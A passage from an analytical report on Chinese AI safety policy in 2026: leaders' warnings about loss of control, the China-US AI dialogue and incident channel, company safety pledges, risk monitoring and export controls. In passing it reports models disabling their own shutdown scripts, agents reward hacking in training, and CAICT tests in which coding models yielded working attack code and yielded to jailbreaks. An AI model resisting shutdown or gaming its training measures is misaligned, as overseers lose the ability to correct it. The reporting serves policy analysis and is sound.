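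The Asia Society, an American think tank, was more sceptical. Its *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, written after a large AI conference in Shanghai in July, concludes that Chinese authorities still focus on information security and political content. It predicts little progress on proposals about loss of control, and better prospects for cooperation against people who misuse AI in cyber, biological or chemical attacks. TC260's panels on runaway models, published weeks later, show that at least one official committee takes loss of control seriously.

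## Loss of control in leaders' speeches and in talks with the United States

TC260's framework raised the danger of AI escaping human control almost two years before Xi Jinping is known to have used the phrase "loss of control" about AI. In between, Chinese leaders spoke about AI risks several times, to quite different audiences. An instruction to the Politburo can change what ministries do, but a warning to foreign executives at Davos commits a leader to little.

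| Date | Speaker and audience | How the speaker paired development and security | Danger named |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Central Committee, to party and state officials | "Positive interaction" between high-quality development and high-level security | None specific to AI |
| January 2025 | Vice-premier Ding Xuexiang, to the World Economic Forum in Davos | A driver needs working brakes before accelerating | Disorderly competition between countries |
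| April 2025 | Xi, to the Politburo | Unprecedented opportunities and unprecedented risks | None; AI should be "safe, reliable and controllable" |
| June 2026 | Premier Li Qiang, to the "Summer Davos" meeting in Dalian | Governments must not delay regulation | Humanity losing control |
| July 2026 | Xi, to the World AI Conference in Shanghai | Prosperity alongside security | Loss of control; malicious use |
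| September 2026 | State security minister Chen Yixin, to readers of the CAC's magazine | Promote AI while strengthening security and governance | Political subversion, cyberattacks, espionage |
| September and November 2026 | Xi, to Donald Trump | Develop and manage AI for good | AI escaping human control |

### The plenum, Davos and the Politburo

The Central Committee's July 2024 decision called for AI safety supervision in its section on national security, in the same passage as disaster relief, workplace accidents, food and drug safety, and biosecurity. It covered generative AI and online content separately, in the section on culture. The drafters therefore seem to have had public safety in mind, and not only control of what chatbots tell people. A study guide for cadres that summer went further, telling them to give up growth that sacrifices safety and to regulate before harm occurs.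 Neither document assigned the job to a ministry.

The best-known image in this series comes from Ding Xuexiang's speech at Davos in January 2025. Ding, who sits on the party's top leadership body and oversees science policy, compared AI to a car on a motorway and said that drivers who don't trust the brakes won't dare to press the accelerator. His point was that security makes speed possible. The comparison is persuasive up to a point, but it doesn't help a regulator who thinks a particular model should not be released at all. Ding also gave no instructions to officials in China.

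At a Politburo session in April 2025, Xi told members to speed up work on AI laws, policies, application rules and ethical norms, and to build systems for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The rest of the session was mainly about self-reliance and putting AI to use.

Officials have since repeated Xi's list in the AI Plus programme and in the party's recommendations for the 2026–2030 plan, as Howard Wang's account of formulations predicts. However, fifteen months after the session, Xi was still calling for the same systems, which suggests that officials had found it easier to repeat the list than to build the institutions.

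### Loss of control enters the speeches

Chinese leaders' speeches began to mention loss of control in 2026. In January, Xi warned a Politburo study session about it while discussing future technologies in general. In June, Li Qiang applied the idea to AI. According to the OECD's *Chinese Premier Warns of AI Risks, Urges Global Regulation*, Li warned that humanity could end up "losing control" if governments put off regulation, and also mentioned jobs, security threats and ethical lapses. That summary is AI-generated, so it is better evidence of Li's theme than of his exact words.

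In July, Xi gave the opening speech at the World AI Conference, his first in-person appearance there. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by an American institute that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, quotes him in English. Xi said AI was advancing at "staggering speed", so countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". He then repeated his list from April 2025 almost item for item.

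The sequence roughly fits the view that formulations work as orders. Xi raised loss of control with the Politburo, his premier used the term about AI five months later, and Xi then made it public himself. But one part of the speech may have originated at a lower level. Xi spoke of "inherent and secondary risks" (内生和衍生风险), the names of two of the three risk classes in TC260's framework. Either his speechwriters borrowed from the committee, or both drew on internal documents that outsiders can't see.

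Analysts who commented for DigiChina disagreed about how significant it was. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group thought the placement mattered because leaders used to leave safety until the end of a speech or mention it in a brief list, whereas Xi gave it a prominent position. He had also given it more attention at a national science conference a few days earlier. Lu linked the change to the strength of Chinese models. When they lagged, officials could treat the safety of the underlying models as a distant concern and regulate applications instead. Singer and Sheehan's approach also suggests that officials would pay more attention to the safety of the underlying models as those models improved.

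Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, was more cautious. She thought "loss of control" probably did mean AI systems running amok, but she saw no clear sign that leaders shared Western safety researchers' worry that a system might pursue goals its makers never intended. "Control" has meanings in Chinese policy ranging from political control to a preference for domestic technology. The day before the speech, the party's main theoretical journal had published an essay that extended human control to include preserving people's own judgement and power.

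The speech is compatible with either fear, but the two would lead to different policies. If leaders fear that a model could resist shutdown, they need engineers who can test for it, whereas if they fear that people will hand too much of their thinking to machines, they could respond with rules for schools and offices and leave the laboratories alone.

Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China made the prediction that is easiest to check. She expected regulation to tighten, with more testing of models' capabilities before release and stricter rules on what companies may release. She also pointed out that Xi had reaffirmed China's support for open-source AI, although the risks of releasing models openly grow as the models improve. Since July, officials have promised a law and standards for the whole life cycle of AI, and TC260 has written more about runaway models. These steps are in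 line with what she expected, but so far they are only promises and advice.

The two initiatives that accompanied the speech were aimed mostly at foreign governments. The CAC's initiative dealt with the global governance of AI agents and included a section on respecting "diverse governance models". The NDRC's offered developing countries help with AI. China also founded the Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization, which Schaefer regards as a counterweight to Western-led bodies. Xi's warning about loss of control was therefore part of an offer of Chinese leadership, and it is hard to separate concern about the risk from the pursuit of leadership.

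### The state security minister's list

Two months later Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote about AI risk in the magazine of the CAC, the internet regulator. According to China Daily's summary, *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), he called AI a new strategic battleground among major powers and wanted China to promote it while strengthening security and governance. The English summary doesn't show whether he used the exact Chinese wording of the "development and security" formulation.

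Most of the dangers Chen describes come from enemies. He says hostile forces use generative AI to spread rumours cheaply, which he calls a direct threat to "political, institutional and ideological security", and foreign spies use it to collect data. Some countries and organisations can now find flaws in computer systems and mount sophisticated attacks on China's infrastructure. Careless citizens also enter secrets into foreign chatbots. Like TC260, Chen counts foreign restrictions on technology exports among the challenges.

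Chen treats AI-assisted cyberattacks, a frontier risk, seriously. But in China Daily's account he says nothing about AI systems escaping control, which Xi had raised only two months before. The omission is weak evidence of disagreement, since a newspaper summary leaves things out and a minister in charge of counter-espionage would naturally focus on espionage.

Chen recommended closer coordination between ministries, stronger security reviews, and a new AI security supervision platform to monitor risks and give early warning. He also asked for faster progress on specific laws covering AI research, development, use and oversight. A law on research would fill the gap left by the generative AI measures. The platform is harder to judge because its operators could watch for dangerous behaviour by models or spend their time on political rumours, which come first in Chen's list.

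The article makes much the same argument about AI that Chen's predecessor, Chen Wenqing, made about the whole economy in 2020, and Zeng's account fits both arguments.

### Beijing's answer to calls for a slowdown

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, published an essay arguing that developers should pace the most advanced AI so that safety research can catch up. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed. *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* (Lim, 2026), a column in Singapore's Straits Times, reports that Amodei also described AI development as a race between democratic and authoritarian regimes.

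On 14 September, China's foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, responded that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper sound global governance of AI. He objected to the essay's tone and to the rivalry in it, but the sentence Lim quotes does not address the argument that safety research needs more time. It is therefore weak evidence of what Chinese officials think of the risk itself. Lim reads Beijing as willing to deal with AI risks but wanting an equal part in setting the standards.

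Chinese officials have reason to distrust the proposal. The United States restricts China's access to advanced chips, and it tightened those limits again on 16 November. If both countries slowed down while these limits remained, China would be agreeing to stay behind. An official who believes that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security would conclude that a slowdown sacrifices both goals of the "development and security" formulation.

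The proposal China turned down came from American company executives, not the American government. Trump opposed it and rejected calls to slow down, writing on social media "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The episode is therefore poor evidence of what Beijing would do if Washington made a serious offer.

Two weeks after the rebuke, Guo took a different tone, saying that China was willing to keep talking to the United States through the intergovernmental dialogue on AI and other channels, and that the United Nations should be at the centre of global governance, according to a Japanese-language Xinhua report. In November, another spokeswoman, Mao Ning, was asked about an AI supply-chain agreement between the United States and nine other countries. According to China News Service, she called AI the common wealth of humanity, rejected "closed and exclusive" small circles, and urged all sides to promote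 AI's "development and governance" (发展和治理). Her phrase uses "governance" in place of "security", a word that foreign listeners might well hear as a reference to state control.

### The dialogue and the incident channel

Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes the first official dialogue on AI between China and the United States, held in Geneva in May 2024 and led on the Chinese side by the foreign ministry's department for North America. That November in Lima, Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed that humans must keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

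The 2026 dialogue began as part of trade negotiations. Chinese and American teams held their eighth round of economic talks in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September, and Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported an announcement by China's ministry of commerce that AI had been on the agenda. The ministry later said that Vice-premier He Lifeng and the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had led the dialogue. It added that the two sides would hold the next session before the end of November and had agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

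Putting the dialogue there has advantages, since He Lifeng and Bessent are senior, meet regularly and can make trade-offs. But neither is a specialist in AI safety, and He used to run the NDRC. If the trade talks collapse, the safety dialogue could end too. More broadly, the Asia Society's analysts think neither country yet has the bureaucracy it needs to draw up and carry out agreements on AI.

Xi and Trump met at the White House on 24 September. According to The Business Times' *'Under human control': Xi urges AI safeguards at White House summit* (2026), Xi said that the two countries had the ability and responsibility to keep AI's development "always under human control". Trump, who had written that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", talked about common interests.

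Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote on 25 September, in *Before the first AI crisis*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology in the United States, that the summit had ended without an agreement on AI, though American officials had announced plans for an incident line before the leaders met. The next day, however, both governments published the outcome. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) listed the incident line and a dialogue on "AI-related risks and benefits", with another round in November. ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) added that the two sides would speed up work on military crisis communications.

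Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House calls the talks between the United States and China the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Chinese officials call them a dialogue on artificial intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, so the American name does not mean that the talks are about machines that outperform people at everything.

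*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, proposes an agenda for the November session. It quotes someone involved in the Chinese negotiations as saying that September had been too rushed for specifics. The post suggests that the two sides first agree on what counts as a major risk and which model behaviour amounts to serious loss of control. They would then decide which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what happens if one side doesn't comply. The post also calls for the talks to give China and other countries a fuller voice.

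By mid-November, the governments had not publicly answered these sensible questions. Bessent said the coming talks would cover methods of testing models and a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still didn't say who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

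It is unclear whether the session took place by the deadline. Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of an Asia-Pacific summit. He Lifeng attended and Bessent had travelled with Trump, so the two could have held a session there. But neither Xinhua's readout of the leaders' meeting nor press reports of Bessent's remarks afterwards mention one. On 24 November the Chinese magazine Caixin published an article by Gilad Abiri that still described the next dialogue as scheduled for that month.

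The accounts of what the leaders agreed in Shenzhen also differ:

- In Xinhua's readout, Xi said that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination, guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control (确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下). The sentence comes at the end of a paragraph on Taiwan, trade, drugs, migrants and telephone fraud.
- Trump told the American broadcaster NBC that both men favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but that they "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day he said he would not allow strong regulation of the technology.
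- Bessent described an agreement that humans must always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. The Chinese readout does not mention military AI.

The two countries' accounts have only the general aim of human control in common, and it is loosely worded. Abiri rightly points out that the channel works only after something has gone wrong. He thinks the next subject should be what developers must do before they release a powerful system.

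### A real shift, or cheap diplomacy

Optimists point to the number and consistency of the statements. MIRI's memo collects Chinese declarations since 2017 and treats them as evidence that Beijing wants to cooperate. Scholars at Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre at a leading Beijing university, argue that China has repeatedly shown itself open to dialogue. They add that instability from AI-enabled cyber operations or biological research would quickly cross borders. In May, before Trump's visit to Beijing, *Ahead of Beijing* by Kelly, Beall and Elmgren presented loss of control as common ground between the United States and China. Because the Chinese government fears losing power to anyone, it has good reason to fear losing it to AI.

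Statements alone can't show what the speakers would give up for safety, though. Most of those that mention loss of control were made to foreign audiences, in Dalian, Shanghai, Washington and Shenzhen. They let China appear more responsible than an American president who opposes regulation, without burdening Chinese companies. Lu, who noticed the change in Xi's emphasis, left open whether it was strategic or opportunistic. She added that China still imposes only modest requirements on the models underlying AI services.

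The diplomatic reading does not easily explain why Xi raised loss of control at the Politburo session of January 2026, where he was speaking to the people who run the country and had little to gain abroad. The wording of his later remarks also looks more settled than ordinary diplomatic politeness. He used "always under human control" in Washington and again in Shenzhen, and the CAC has the Xinhua readout with the Chinese wording on its website. If ministries start repeating the phrase in domestic policy documents, it will be on its way to becoming a formulation in its own right.

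The evidence suggests that leaders have become more willing to talk about loss of control and are probably more worried about it, but not yet that their priorities have changed. The development-and-security formulation explains little of this change, since it was already in use in 2024, when leaders did not mention loss of control.

The incident channel could supply better evidence, because it would be hard for China to use honestly. China would have to tell its main rival about failures at its own companies, and those companies would have to tell the government first. An occasion to use the channel may come soon. The German Marshall Fund's list of models that acted outside the limits of their safety tests in 2026 is mostly American, but it includes Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

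## What regulators, companies and institutes do about frontier risks

In 2026, several Chinese companies tested models for dangerous abilities, delayed releases or left hacking data out of training, mostly to limit cyberattacks. These choices are better evidence that safety is a priority than leaders' warnings about loss of control, because developers give up time, money or customers to make them. State bodies moved more slowly, and most of their own tests still concern content.

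### An association with both goals in its name

Several governments have set up AI safety institutes, public bodies that study the most advanced models and in some cases test them. China's counterpart is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which launched in February 2025 beside an international AI summit in Paris. It is a network of eight existing institutions:

- Tsinghua University and Peking University;
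- the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences;
- two bodies under the industry ministry: the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), an influential think tank, and the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID).

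The association's main function is to represent China abroad. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) found few signs that it would test models itself, as the British and American institutes do. In mid-2025 it seemed to have no staff or budget of its own, whereas the British institute had started with £50 million a year and over 100 full-time employees. The association's leaders say they have the government's support, but the exact relationship is unclear.

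The name of China's AI safety institute follows the development-and-security formulation. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) called the pairing unsurprising in a Chinese institution. The English name puts safety first, while the Chinese name (中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络) puts development first, as the party's phrase does. Singer and colleagues suspect that the founders wanted to stress safety to foreigners and development at home. The English order may also copy the term "AI safety institute", which foreign governments would recognise. Singer and colleagues also suggest that CCID, which has little background in AI, may have joined to represent the development side.

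The formulation left room for frontier risks in this case. The association's launch document called for early-warning thresholds for AI systems that might pose catastrophic or existential risks. But Singer and colleagues think the government backed the association mainly to gain a place in international discussions. China was not among the ten founding members of the international network of safety institutes in November 2024.

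Seventeen months after the launch, the association was still mostly organising dialogue. In July 2026 it held a closed workshop in Shanghai for more than 70 people, including delegates from Britain and the United States. Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance (2026), in *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"*, reports that Andrew Yao named misuse, "long-horizon loss of control" and "cognitive erosion" as risks, and presented his team's work on automated safety tests.

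The association's members do the testing. Paul Triolo, writing for the Asia Society, says the Shanghai laboratory builds the tools for evaluating models, while institutes in Beijing define which risks matter. He calls the laboratory perhaps the country's most capable evaluator, but it also develops models that compete with those it would judge. Triolo found little public evidence that it could legally demand access to a company's model before release.

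### Promises and published results

The most demanding pledge that Chinese developers have signed comes from an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework with risk thresholds and the steps it would take if a model crossed them. Zhipu signed at the time, and 01.AI and MiniMax signed in Paris the following February. None of the three had kept the promise when AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reviewed their record after the 2025 Shanghai conference.

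More companies signed domestic pledges. In December 2024, 17 companies signed one from the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a consortium that the industry ministry guides. CnAISDA organised a second round in 2025, which DeepSeek did not join. The alliance also drew up commitments on AI agents, which have 13 signatories according to AI Safety in China.

Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and Concordia AI published risk thresholds in 2025. A "yellow line" is an early warning that calls for stronger safeguards and a controlled release, and a "red line" calls for suspending development or deployment. The thresholds cover seven areas, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, deception and self-replication. No model crossed a red line in the laboratory's tests. The thresholds do not bind the laboratory's competitors or any regulator.

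Chinese companies publish very little about their own safety tests. SemiAnalysis, a Californian research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), it could match published safety results to 31 of them, and only nine had such results at or before launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 models. The remaining 13 had some disclosure but no results for the specific model.

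These figures probably exaggerate the neglect. They count a small update the same as a flagship model, and they include years when safety reports were rare everywhere. Companies also test in private, and every public chatbot must pass the content tests for filing, whose results go to the CAC. But a foreign buyer or researcher who wants to know whether a particular Chinese model helps with malware will usually find nothing published by its developer.

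In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, graded companies' safety practice. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the highest grade was a C+, for Anthropic. DeepSeek failed, but so did Elon Musk's xAI and the French company Mistral, so its grade doesn't show a specifically Chinese attitude. The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) also criticised the American companies' published frameworks because some lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear decision-makers.

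### What companies changed in 2026

Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, released its model GLM-5.3 in stages, AI Safety in China reported in September. In a staged release, a developer first offers limited access and publishes the weights later. Unlike publishing the weights on the first day, this gives the developer time to find problems while it can still withdraw the model. The weights were public by 22 October, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026), so the delay seems to have lasted only weeks.

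Moonshot AI went further with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced on 24 October. ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that the company removed data related to cyberattacks from its training text and from its exercises for reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward, but kept the model's general coding skills. Moonshot said it aimed not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

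Moonshot's aim of not extending the frontier is weaker than it sounds, because the frontier includes the best closed American models. A joint American and British evaluation put the previous model, Kimi K3, roughly level with American models from six months earlier, according to Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security. A model at that level doesn't extend the frontier, but once people have downloaded its weights, Moonshot can't watch for attackers and cut them off as the developer of a closed model can. Users could also train the missing skills back in, and a model that programs well already has much of the skill needed for hacking.

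Moonshot's motives are uncertain. Its announcement came eight days after the Chinese government proposed to ban exports of AI technology for generating malware. Kimi K3 also alarmed American officials, and limits on hacking might calm foreign customers. Even so, the company accepted a disadvantage that no Chinese safety rule then required.

AI Safety in China also reported in October that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had a new safety department, and described how DeepSeek tries to stop its agents from "reward hacking", or gaming the measure used to score them in training. DeepSeek's work bears directly on loss of control, since an agent that cheats in training may also cheat in use. ByteDance's department is harder to interpret because *anquan*, the word translated as "safety", could refer to dangerous capabilities or forbidden posts.

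### Concordia AI's risk monitor

Outside evaluations give some idea of whether such measures work. Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform gives Chinese and foreign models a risk index in four domains: cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. Some of the most capable model families have low risk scores, so the index evidently reflects safeguards as well as capabilities.

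Concordia AI's *10 key insights* summarises the platform's first results, which track the "cumulative maximum", the highest index any model has reached so far. Over a year it rose 31 per cent for cyberattacks, 38 per cent for biological risks, 17 per cent for chemical risks and 50 per cent for loss of control. Because the measure records only the highest score, it can never fall, and a single badly protected model can produce the whole increase. It is a sensible measure of the worst tool available to an attacker, but a poor guide to what a typical developer does.

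The trends for particular companies were less alarming. The indices for OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models stayed low in all four domains. Those for DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax spiked early, then declined in areas such as cyberattacks. Some Chinese developers were therefore already reducing risk before the changes of 2026.

In May 2026, AI Safety in China reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. One plausible reason is that companies know how to train models to refuse requests, and Chinese companies have had to do so for political questions since 2023. Refusal training does little to stop a model from resisting shutdown or cheating on a test. The August update reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. New tests may account for part of the jump, since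 Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of the platform in July.

### How state bodies rank the risks

CAICT, which helps the industry ministry with AI standards and company commitments, published a 58-page report on AI safety in November 2025. It proposed ranking risks by the severity and likelihood of harm and the maturity of the technology. AI Safety in China summarises the report.

| Priority | CAICT's example | Reasoning |
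|---|---|---|
| High | None given | Serious harm, likely, and already visible in current systems |
| Medium | Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries | Less severe, but likely, with mature technology |
| Medium to low | Self-awareness and loss of control in AI with human-level general abilities | Very severe, but unlikely soon, with immature technology |
| Low | Uses still at the proof-of-concept stage; risks of limited scope | Little present threat |

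The ranking makes sense for an agency deciding what to inspect this year, but it works less well for rare and enormous dangers. If a loss-of-control disaster would cost 10 trillion yuan and had a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in a given year, its expected cost would be 10 billion yuan a year, ten times that of a data leak that was certain to happen and cost 1 billion. CAICT partly allows for this by recommending long-term monitoring and technical preparation. Its estimate of likelihood may also have become outdated quickly, since ten months later TC260 described models that had disabled their own shutdown scripts.

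CAICT tested 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai for cyberattack risks. It rated two as high risk, nine as medium risk and four as low risk or "controllable". People without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7 per cent of attempts, and 9.5 per cent of outputs could do real harm without any changes. The models rejected fewer than 40 per cent of advanced attempts to trick them. AI Safety in China called it surprising that the report didn't discuss biological, chemical or nuclear risks, which CAICT's president had called important.

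The industry ministry's next project was closer to the content rules. On 13 July 2026 one of its research centres began recruiting companies to build a national safety benchmark for generative AI. Richard Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, lists its six dimensions as content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy protection and trustworthiness. The benchmark is to cover 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as in the generative AI standard, so the list is probably the same. It will also test "jailbreaks", prompts that bypass a model's safeguards, which matters for misuse. None of the six dimensions measures whether a model could help to make a weapon or escape control. The centre published its notice four days before Xi's warning in Shanghai about loss of control.

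### Open-weight models and the export controls

The goals of promoting AI and keeping it safe conflict most directly over open-weight models. Alvin Graylin of the Asia Society reports that Chinese developers earn little at home from text models and depend increasingly on foreign customers. Free downloads attract those customers and support China's claim to share AI with poorer countries. But developers lose control of every downloaded copy, as TC260's framework warns.

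Openness can also help defenders. In the same Asia Society collection, Kristy Loke describes a cyber incident at the model-hosting site Hugging Face that involved an OpenAI system. An American closed model refused requests for help with the defence, so the defenders used Z.ai's open GLM-5.2. When CnAISDA launched, Fu Ying conceded that people could misuse open models more easily but argued that outsiders can find their faults sooner.

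In July 2026 the commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models. The options included barring public release, according to a Reuters report cited by CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) quoted analysts who expected regulation to change soon. But heads of Chinese laboratories told Graylin that month that the government had not pressed them to close their models.

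The development-and-security formulation was not enough to predict how the government would treat open-weight models. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, reads Xi's July speech as a version of the formulation, with openness as the first point and controllability as the second, and concludes that the government had not yet decided how to balance them. The Jamestown Foundation, in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*, expected officials to manage models in tiers (分级管理), possibly with tighter checks on the strongest.

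On 16 October the commerce and science ministries published a draft revision of China's list of controlled technology exports. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports that it would prohibit the export of 14 technologies and restrict 26 more. The ministries called this routine management aimed at no particular country. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) counts 23 AI technologies, including models, agents and computing clusters. The draft treats different ways of sending AI abroad differently:

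| What a company sends abroad | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Access to a model through its website, app or programming interface | Not covered |
| A model containing restricted technology, for use on servers abroad | Covered |
| AI technology that generates or mutates malware | Export prohibited |
| AI tools that find security flaws | Export restricted |

Specified exports need advance registration until the ministries settle the final list. DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release and foreign licensing by 22 October, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). Catherine Thorbecke concluded in her Straits Times column *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) that Beijing was letting the outflow continue while making clear that it could stop it.

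The draft's treatment of online access is sensible for frontier safety because the model stays on its developer's servers. The ban on exporting malware technology explicitly covers a frontier harm and gives ministries the power to stop it, so the draft, if adopted, would give more attention to cyberattacks than any existing Chinese AI rule. It would do nothing about biological weapons or loss of control, and because it is a list of exports, it wouldn't restrict what Chinese users do within China.

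The controls could equally serve to keep valuable technology out of foreign hands. A contributor to DigiChina's forum on Xi's speech had already found it unclear whether talk of such controls reflected concern about models' behaviour or fear of leaking know-how. The Trivium China Podcast described officials as weighing competitiveness, security risks and control over the technology together. The ministries' motives will be easier to judge once they refuse a registration. If they approve a commercially valuable model but block a cheaper one that is good at hacking, safety is probably driving the policy.

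### Spending on safety research

No official figure shows how much China spends on frontier safety, but research output is easier to count. Concordia AI found 57 Chinese papers on frontier safety in April 2026, against about 36 in June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). That is a rise of almost 60 per cent, though comparing two single months is a rough method and doesn't measure quality. Most of the research groups are at universities, and the available figures on donations don't show how much reaches independent researchers.

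State laboratories may pay for safety work from general budgets, so the missing figure doesn't prove neglect. Still, officials publicise the sums they put into AI companies and computing power. Some of Graylin's Chinese contacts say that American chip restrictions leave laboratories short of computing power, so they cut back on testing. That is probably true to a small extent, but the same laboratories had enough computing power to train models that rival all but the newest American ones.

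### Whether regulators still care mainly about content

Graylin's Asia Society assessment of Chinese regulators is sceptical and draws partly on contacts close to them. He also found little attention to biological, chemical or nuclear misuse, and said that laboratories treat safety as obeying rules they already find burdensome. Contributors to Lawfare also think Chinese AI rules mainly serve information control, though they expect rules on cyber risks to follow. CAICT's survey supports their view, finding that Chinese safety tests concentrate on domestic laws, policies and values, while foreign tests give more weight to frontier risks.

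Triolo attended the same Shanghai conference and came away more hopeful. He thinks the meaning of *anquan* is beginning to widen and that China's safety community now deserves to be taken seriously. In September, AI Safety in China reported that the country's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and the combination of AI with biology. In December, Thorbecke (2026) argued in *The AI arms race has a new front* that China's AI industry was finding it harder to treat safety as secondary.

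Graylin and Triolo mostly describe different people. Graylin is right about what regulators can enforce, since a chatbot company can fail its filing over political answers but not for building a model that resists shutdown. Triolo describes researchers, standards writers and some developers, whose attention to frontier risks has clearly grown. The two groups have begun to act together mainly on cyberattacks, probably because these already threaten China's own government systems and infrastructure. There are frequent warnings about loss of control but almost no binding action on it.

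Zhou Hui, the Chinese scholar who led the team behind the 2023 model AI law, has proposed letting the State Council suspend the development or deployment of AI systems that pose extreme risks, under strict conditions to prevent abuse. In an essay that AI Safety in China summarised in late 2025, he rejected the idea that China could develop AI first and regulate it later. He also admitted that Chinese lawyers disagreed on whether the country needed a comprehensive AI law.
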